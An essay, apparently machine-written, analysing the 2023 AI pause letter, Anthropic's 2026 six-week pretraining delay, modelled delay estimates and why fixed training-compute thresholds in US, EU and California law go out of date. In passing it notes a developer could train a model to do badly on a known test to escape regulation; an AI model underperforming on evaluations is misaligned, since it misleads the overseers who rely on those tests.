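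The first model much larger than GPT-4 appeared nearly two years after the letter. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released by Musk's company xAI in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* puts the figure at 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times GPT-4's total. OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date the forecasting site Metaculus used to resolve its question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023). A six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended more than 22 months before that announcement.

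Forecasters in 2023 thought GPT-5 was unlikely to come out that year. Prediction markets never put the chance above 13 percent, and in the last three months of the year they put it between 2 and 7 percent. The crowd forecast for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* finished at 2 percent.

These odds count against the letter less than they seem to, because the markets were about release dates and the signatories were worried about training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. With the same gap, a GPT-5 trained in the summer of 2023 would have come out in 2024. In January 2024, one market put the chance of a GPT-5 release by the end of the year at 76 percent, so forecasters who had been right about 2023 also went on to expect GPT-5 too early.

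Training compute for the largest models grew at roughly the rate one would have expected in 2023. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* uses a growth rate of four times a year. At that rate, the largest model would have used 2.8 times GPT-4's compute nine months after GPT-4's release and 14 times after 23 months. The actual multiples were 2.4 for Gemini Ultra and 22 for Grok-3. Compute that grows fourfold each year doubles every six months, so the pause would have delayed at most one doubling.

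Physical limits also make very sudden jumps unlikely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes former OpenAI researcher Rohan Pandey, who argued that it takes time to build the data centres for a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Only xAI's data centre in Memphis was thought large enough to train such a model on a single site.

The signatories were right that laboratories would keep training larger models and that at least one would do so within months. But GPT-5 came out more than two years after the letter, so anyone who signed because it seemed imminent was mistaken.

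### What companies and governments had agreed a year later

No laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium, but several of the smaller requests made progress.

| What the signatories wanted | By September 2023 | By March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A pause by all leading laboratories | None | None |
| A government moratorium if they refused | None | None |
| Shared safety protocols with outside audits | Fifteen companies had promised the White House to test new models, partly with outside experts | Britain and the United States had founded institutes to test models, but audits were still voluntary |
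| Tracking of the largest training runs | No rule | President Biden's executive order required developers to report them |
| Watermarks for synthetic content | The same fifteen companies had promised to develop them | The European Parliament had passed the AI Act, which requires machine-readable marking from a later date |
| New regulators | None | The European Commission had set up an AI Office |

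In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm.

The White House promises are the closest match to the letter. Most of them covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market, which is almost the same threshold the signatories had used. The companies promised to test models above that threshold, whereas the signatories had wanted nobody to train them for six months.

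It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the success of ChatGPT would have alarmed some politicians anyway. The Future of Life Institute claimed early on that its letter had added to momentum that went "far beyond FLI's efforts". One of its two examples was a complaint to the American consumer regulator by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the letter. The other example is better evidence, because UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, used the letter to press governments to act on UNESCO's AI principles.

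The institute hoped only that companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. It never expected to finish the governance work in that time, and within ten days of the letter it wrote that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Nobody paused, so nobody tested whether six months was enough to develop the safety protocols the letter called for. A first set of testing promises took about four months without a pause, but protocols that make a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt are harder to develop. In November 2026, more than three and a half years after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model because its alignment and security weren't yet good enough. If one of the best-funded laboratories still hadn't solved these problems to its own satisfaction by then, six months in 2023 would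 almost certainly not have been enough.

### What supporters and critics thought

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian in September 2023 that the letter had made more impact than expected, citing hearings in the US Senate and the summit Britain was planning at Bletchley Park. On this view, asking for a pause was partly a way to get attention, and the letter could succeed even if no pause followed.

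What laboratory staff have since been willing to sign gives this some support. The sample of prominent signatories that the institute published in 2023 includes only three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and none from OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, and they wrote that the world still lacked the means to slow the whole field deliberately. The concern had clearly spread, though the 2026 models may have contributed more to that than the 2023 letter did.

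Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In a March 2023 essay for Time, he called a six-month moratorium better than none but wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He expected the first superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone, and guessed that making such systems safe could take thirty years.

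Later events support Yudkowsky's view that six months was too short. The pause would have expired long before the models that worried people arrived, and the safety problem is still unsolved. The forecast of extinction remains untested because it is about systems that nobody has built. Governments wouldn't impose even a six-month pause, so a permanent worldwide ban had no realistic chance in 2023. Asking for a short pause first was a reasonable tactic for people who wanted a long one.

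Other critics thought the letter fed the industry's hype. In the letter's first footnote, the institute cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. The four replied that the institute had directed attention to imaginary future minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose synthetic content and document their training data.

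This criticism combines a view about priorities with a forecast. Someone who expected very powerful systems could still have thought that legislators should deal with data theft first, and nothing since has refuted that view. The forecast, that talk of such systems was fantasy, now looks wrong. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The critics had a better case against the early claim that GPT-5 was in training, which did make the danger look nearer than it was.

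### The catch-up objection

Another objection was that the effects of a pause would soon disappear, for example because rivals who didn't pause would catch up with those who did. The Future of Life Institute answered that only a few developers could train such models and that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". That was roughly right in 2023, since Google needed almost nine months from GPT-4's release to match it. But the pause would have forbidden only training above GPT-4's level, so laboratories that hadn't reached that level could have kept closing the gap.

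The answer is weaker today. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale. In November 2026, Amodei said the American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a company that paused alone for six months would probably lose its lead.

In the other version, the laboratories that pause later catch up to where they would have been. Chip factories keep working and researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, so progress surges when training resumes. The safety researcher annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the stock of unused methods an "algorithmic overhang" and cites it as a reason to restrict how companies use new models internally rather than when they train them.

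Suppose a laboratory doubles its number of chips every six months. Without a pause, it might train a model with 1.4 times today's compute after three months and one with twice today's compute after six. If it pauses for six months, it skips the first model and trains the second at about the same date. The pause therefore barely delays the second model, and nobody gets the chance to study the first.

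Recent measurements suggest that pausing one part of training leaves a lot of room for progress in the others. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. On a general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers. A laboratory forbidden to run a larger pretraining could still have made that gain.

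Both companies have discussed this problem publicly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks. In Lorica's summary, the limits would give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods.

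Altman complained that the 2023 letter left out the safety issues raised by what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. A ban on training larger models would not have affected the plug-in the company released in late March 2023, which let the model browse the internet.

These examples are good evidence that pausing only large training runs delays AI progress by less than the length of the pause. They are weaker evidence against pausing all research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a cap on the share of a company's computing that it may spend on making models more capable. Such a cap would also slow the search for better methods, so progress would surge less when the cap ended.

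### Conditions in place of a date

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, published in October 2025, had no fixed term. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban was to stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

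A ban on superintelligence depends much less on forecasting than the six-month pause did, because the pause would have worked well only if the danger and the remedy had both arrived when expected. If superintelligence is twenty years away, a ban does little harm in the meantime, and if it is two years away, the ban will still be in force.

But the conditions are hard to apply because, unlike an expiry date, they depend on judgement. Scientists disagree about how close superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be, and the institute didn't specify how many of them must agree to make a broad consensus or whose views would count. It also didn't explain how a company would know that a model in training was about to become superintelligent, so a company that wanted to continue could say that its next model wouldn't be.

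### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei has never supported a full stop to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer and work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

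The second essay nevertheless announced a small pause. Anthropic, which in February had dropped an earlier promise to pause, had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei explained, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

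Anthropic set both a minimum term and a condition, whereas the letter set a minimum term and the superintelligence statement set only conditions. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met the condition. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining some models might spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The transfer of 100 staff is some evidence that Anthropic is giving something up by pausing, but outsiders can't see what it would have done otherwise.

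As a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same.

### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The project thought its model slightly underestimated this postponement.

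The figure comes from a takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The project used it to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if a company put off one pretraining run by six weeks. A key assumption was that research and development continued in the meantime. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the model gives a wide range of possible delays, and the published figure is the middle of that range.

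Two or three days is 5 to 7 percent of 42 days, so in the simulation the company makes up more than nine-tenths of the lost time, which is consistent with the catch-up objection. The assumption about research explains most of this. Researchers who can't start the big run in November can still test ideas on smaller models and use what they learn in the run they start in January.

In the same model, a 14-day wait that companies keep applying has a larger effect than a six-week delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's model separately to see how long such waits would postpone superintelligence.

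| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Modelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
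| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The waits have more effect because they recur. Each new AI model starts helping with research two weeks late, so the model it helps to build is late too. The lost time accumulates slowly, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The results agree fairly well, but they all come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed. If AI speeds up research less than that model assumes, or if large training runs matter more, the true figures could be quite different.

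Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and Lifland considers it minor, but they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a lot for a company to give up when its rivals are a few months behind, and it gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks to work before there are new weights to steal. Neither effect depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive. But Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The measures fall far short of that, since even the 60-day wait, applied to every model, adds only about four months.

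## Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Governments used training compute as their proxy, as the pause letter had, and set thresholds of 10^26 operations in the American executive order and 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. These thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them, while the compute needed to build a model of a given ability falls every year and the compute that leading companies use rises.

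### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator who wants developers to take precautions during training has to know which models need them before training starts. Capability tests can't help, because there is no model to test yet. But developers know roughly how many operations a run will take, since they have to reserve and budget for thousands of chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give this as one of six reasons for using compute.

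Outsiders can also check the compute figure afterwards. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their records show roughly how much computing a customer used without revealing the model's design or data. The count means the same thing at every company, whatever chips it uses. Capability tests are much harder to compare because two laboratories can test the same ability in different ways. A developer who wants to avoid regulation can also train a model to do badly on a known test, whereas cutting training compute to stay under a threshold usually produces a weaker model.

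Training runs that use more compute also cost more money. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or trial runs. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small companies.

Compute is only a rough measure of danger. It affects prediction errors, which affect ability, which affects risk, and each link is loose. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

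Training compute was a better proxy for a model's ability when the EU drafted its AI Act than it is now. According to Epoch AI, pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and more pre-training consistently produced a stronger model.

### The forecast inside the number

A threshold of 10^25 training operations separates stronger models from weaker ones only while that many operations produce roughly the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, keeps rising as researchers find better designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Later developers therefore need fewer operations for the same result.

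Let *C* be the number of operations a capability needs today, and suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *n* years the same capability needs *C* / *g*ⁿ operations.

Suppose a regulator decided in 2023 that models trained with 10^25 operations were the weakest ones worth watching. If efficiency triples each year, a developer in 2026 can match them with about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, 10^22 operations are enough. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost of the chips falls from $7 million to about $260,000 in the first case and $7,000 in the second, even if chips get no cheaper.

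So a fixed threshold meant to mark a level of ability depends on a forecast that either *g* will stay close to 1 or somebody will lower the threshold in time.

### The pressure to raise it

Other regulators may want to watch only the leading developers, whose new models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. These regulators would have to keep raising the threshold, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, it grows about ninetyfold in three years, so a threshold that started at 10^25 would have to reach about 9 × 10^26 in that time to keep covering only the leaders.

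Cheaper computing also makes a fixed threshold go out of date. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations costs a little over a third as much after three years. More small companies can then afford to cross the threshold, although cheaper computing doesn't make a model trained with that many operations more dangerous.

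If efficiency triples each year and the largest runs grow 4.5 times a year, a threshold that tracks a constant level of ability and one that tracks the leaders can start at the same number and differ by a factor of about 2,500 three years later. A single fixed number will be too high to track constant ability and too low to track the leaders.

Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could keep the option of banning dangerous training runs, and concludes that the limit must come down as methods improve. Barnett expects that compute limits would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold and review it periodically. Both recommendations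 can be right, because a ban has to cover every model above a given level of danger, while a reporting rule may only need to cover the leading models.

The future growth of the largest runs is also a forecast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts slower growth, because bigger projects take longer and investors will want to see returns before funding the next step. If the largest runs only doubled each year, a threshold for the leaders would have to rise eightfold in three years instead of ninetyfold.

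The formula also holds ability constant, though the danger posed by a given level of ability can change. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If defences against cyberattacks improve, for example, or if tests show that models at a given level of ability do little harm, regulators can leave the threshold alone or raise it.

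### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Barnett gives a range for yearly growth in efficiency, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. How quickly a threshold of 10^25 FLOP goes out of date depends heavily on which rate is used.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3 years 1 month |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2 years 1 month |
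| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 | 12 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things. The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone, which looked at how much less computing language models needed to reach the same prediction error. It found a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

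In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured performance on tests instead. Any one test is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability equals *k* × log(compute) + *b*, where *k* is how much ability rises with extra compute and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods.

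Estimating *k* required groups of models that differed in size but not in training method. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate of 6 is very uncertain, with a full range of 1 to 50. Two of the Llama groups give rates of 5 and 4, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives 20. Extra computing raised ability less in the Llama 3.1 group, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why that group was different. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest ability, their central estimate was 9.

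The highest estimates come from a more direct method, which tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of ability and measures how fast that record falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the estimated fall is a factor of about 60 a year with one way of averaging across levels and 16 with another. Rates for single levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000.

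Critics of this approach objected to including Grok-3 and the largest Llama 3.1. They thought these models had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so an ordinary successor would look like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok-3 and reached a similar level with much less computing, though the field's methods had not improved tenfold in that week. But leaving out both models only lowers the estimate of 60 to 44 and doesn't change the estimate of 16, so the wide spread between levels is a better reason for doubt.

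The compute needed to match a given model can't keep falling 60-fold a year for long. After three years at that rate, matching a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about $32 in computing, less than half of the $72 that Karpathy spent in 2026 on a model of GPT-2's class.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count models that learned from other models. Ho and colleagues left them out because they wanted to know how much ability a model gets from its own training run. The direct approach includes them. That seems better for a regulator, who needs to know how little compute developers need now that they can learn from every model they can access.

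### Gains that depend on scale

The formula uses one value of *g* for every size of model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this is a mistake. They trained small language models with and without the improvements of the past decade and measured how much computing each improvement saved. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network language researchers commonly used before 2017, but the actual gain from all the improvements together was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total at small scale was under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

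Experiments with models of different sizes accounted for most of the missing progress. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, over the LSTM grows with training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the amounts of compute used in 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of data adds a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements add a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

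That total depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth of GPT-2's size, and the compute budgets of 2023 were far larger than any the researchers tested. A small error in the slope would change the 350 considerably. The finding that gains grow with scale is more certain than the exact figure.

Gundlach and colleagues also showed that the measured rate depends on the baseline model. They considered mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Compared with an LSTM, these models become about 63 percent more efficient each year as budgets grow. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always about twice as efficient, so the yearly gain is zero.

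Using a historical rate in the formula creates a serious problem. If *C* is what a developer needed in 2023, *g* has to measure improvement over 2023 methods, but much of the progress since 2012 came from a switch to transformers that developers had already made by then. The direct estimates start from 2023 models and are well above 3, partly because they include learning from other models and training after the pre-training stage. The right rate for a regulator is therefore probably higher than 3, but the evidence isn't good enough to write any particular rate into law.

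Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about banning the largest training runs. If many improvements only help at large scale, a ban also prevents developers from benefiting from them, so the limit would need lowering less often than a threefold yearly gain implies. But this doesn't help a threshold that only triggers extra duties, because developers above it keep training larger models, discover what works at that scale, and can use the results to teach smaller ones.

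### What an operation count leaves out

Regulators could account for better pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI argues that this probably won't be enough, because developers now get much of a model's ability from other kinds of work, and nobody knows how to convert that work into an equivalent amount of pre-training.

OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, is an early example of a large gain in ability from a small amount of extra training compute. It had additional training in reasoning and spent longer reasoning before it answered. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though OpenAI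 hasn't published the figure.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, scores 2.28. With their average value of *k*, closing that gap through pre-training alone would have taken roughly 21 times as much computing. The estimate ranges from 13 to 70 times if each Llama group's *k* is used separately.

Heim and Koessler predicted in 2024 that work done after pre-training was unlikely to let models "skip multiple generations" of growth in compute. A factor of 21 is about two years' growth of the largest training runs, so o1 already made that forecast doubtful. The forecast had been reasonable, because until then this later work had usually taken about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. They had advised regulators not to count it.

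That advice is now badly out of date. When Epoch AI wrote, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training that starts with a tenth of pre-training's compute catches up in less than half a year. A rule that adds up compute from all stages of training will include reasoning training, but it will still count every operation equally, even when an operation spent on reasoning training adds far more ability than one spent on pre-training.

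A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the computing used to train the teacher. Meta also used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models. Regulators usually count only the student's training run, leaving out the computing used to train the teacher and produce its examples.

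Developers also use models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much computing as was budgeted for pre-training. The EU counts this computing toward its threshold, but the American order didn't. Neither counts the computing used for reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, even though OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

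Some gains in capability need no training. A model that can search the web or run its own code can do things that the same model can't do alone. Users can also ask a model the same question many times and keep the best answer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that developers can shift compute from training to use and get an equally capable system that took fewer operations to train.

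A simple way to add such gains to the formula is to divide by a further factor *r*, giving *C* / (*r* × *g*ⁿ). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. With *r* = 10 and a threefold yearly gain in pre-training, an ability that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 needs about 3.7 × 10^22 in 2026, though some of this reduction is offset by the extra compute used each time somebody runs the model.

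### Hooker's case against thresholds

Before o1 came out, Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Hooker repeated the argument in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

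These comparisons are good evidence that fixed thresholds go out of date, since the small models were mostly newer than the large ones they beat. They are weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide to the capabilities of models from the same year. Training compute also depends on the amount of data, not only on the number of parameters, so a small model trained on far more text can take as many operations to train as a large one.

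Hooker also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler's partial explanation is that the lower number covered the leading models of the time and the higher one covered the next generation. That makes sense if the aim is to monitor the leading models, but it doesn't show that danger begins at either number. Hooker is right that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

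Another worry was that companies would find ways around the compute count. The American order had a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. The count also ignores safety work, so two models that took the same number of operations to train are treated as equally risky even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

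### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for. They too see a threshold as a filter, with tests used afterwards to decide which precautions a model needs. The EU already regulates large websites this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, although that number isn't meant to mark the point where harm begins.

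This answers about half of Hooker's case well. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to pay for unnecessary tests, and those tests will also tell apart the two models that differ only in their safety training. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so the second stage can't correct the mistake. The formula and the o1 comparison both point to mistakes of this kind.

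Regulators can miss fewer capable models by setting the threshold lower than seems necessary. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about tenfold for future improvements in post-training. If efficiency triples each year, better pre-training alone uses up that margin in about two years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the margin lasts one year. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 may have exceeded the whole margin. A compute threshold can still work as a filter, but only if somebody adjusts it often. According to Ansari, the AI Act allows such updates but contains no formula for making them automatically.

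Epoch AI defends the threshold more narrowly, as a way to find the models that most deserve attention, because it expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that require the most compute. OpenAI's releases in 2025 partly contradict this. Transformer reported that the company lacked the compute to scale up pre-training while running its other work, and that it could release a better reasoning model that summer with less pre-training than the previous model. A ranking by pre-training compute would have put the weaker model first. Still, a threshold set well below both models would have covered both, and counting compute from all training stages would have narrowed the difference.

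The defence therefore holds for finding new abilities in leading models, provided that regulators count more than pre-training compute and leave a wide margin, but not for older abilities that now take less compute to reproduce. If a 2023 model was worth watching because it could help somebody build a weapon, a newer model with the same ability is just as worrying even if it took a hundredth of the operations to train, and more people can afford to train it.

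Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a percentile, such as the top few percent of models released in a given year, so that the threshold would automatically keep up with the leading models. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals released that year. Regulators could use the previous year's models instead, but the rule would still miss many models with a dangerous ability once most new models had it. Hooker also wanted to combine compute with several measures of performance, which brings back the problem that developers can manipulate tests.

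Another proposal is to adjust the threshold for efficiency, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. A law could refer to 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency", and regulators would convert that into current operations each year. Heim and Koessler advised against this because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure efficiency, and because companies might have to reveal trade secrets to prove their figures. The range of current estimates supports their advice. After three years, a regulator would divide the threshold by 27 using the lowest figure in Barnett's range, or by 216,000 using the highest.

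## Compute thresholds in law and the models they missed

Between 2023 and 2025, governments in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento each used a fixed amount of training compute to decide which developers were legally required to test their models, publish safety information or report to the authorities. None of them banned large training runs.

| | US executive order | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
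|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | October 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework |
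| Who can change the number | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The legislature |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force | In force |

### What each threshold triggers

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update that definition regularly. The 10^26 figure applied until the Secretary set a definition. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would keep the figure and collect reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule.

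The American threshold covered almost nobody. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It came out a month after the executive order was revoked, although xAI would have had to report the training run while it was under way.

The EU set its lower threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it is about as capable as the most advanced models, and regulators presume that any model trained with more compute than the threshold meets this test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. European legislators explained in the Act's preamble that compute was one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time.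 That explains why they used compute, but not why they chose 10^25. The best available explanation for the number is still Heim and Koessler's, that it covered the leading models of the day.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have defined frontier models by a compute threshold. He argued in part that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but much lighter duties.

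The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out those duties in its analysis of the final bill. Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million.

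The revenue test keeps the heavier duties off small companies. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million late in the process to satisfy opponents. They also included a forecast in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

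### How many models cross the EU's line

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) points out that a legal definition of the frontier can be too broad or too narrow. The EU's compute threshold risks becoming too broad, while California's already looks too narrow.

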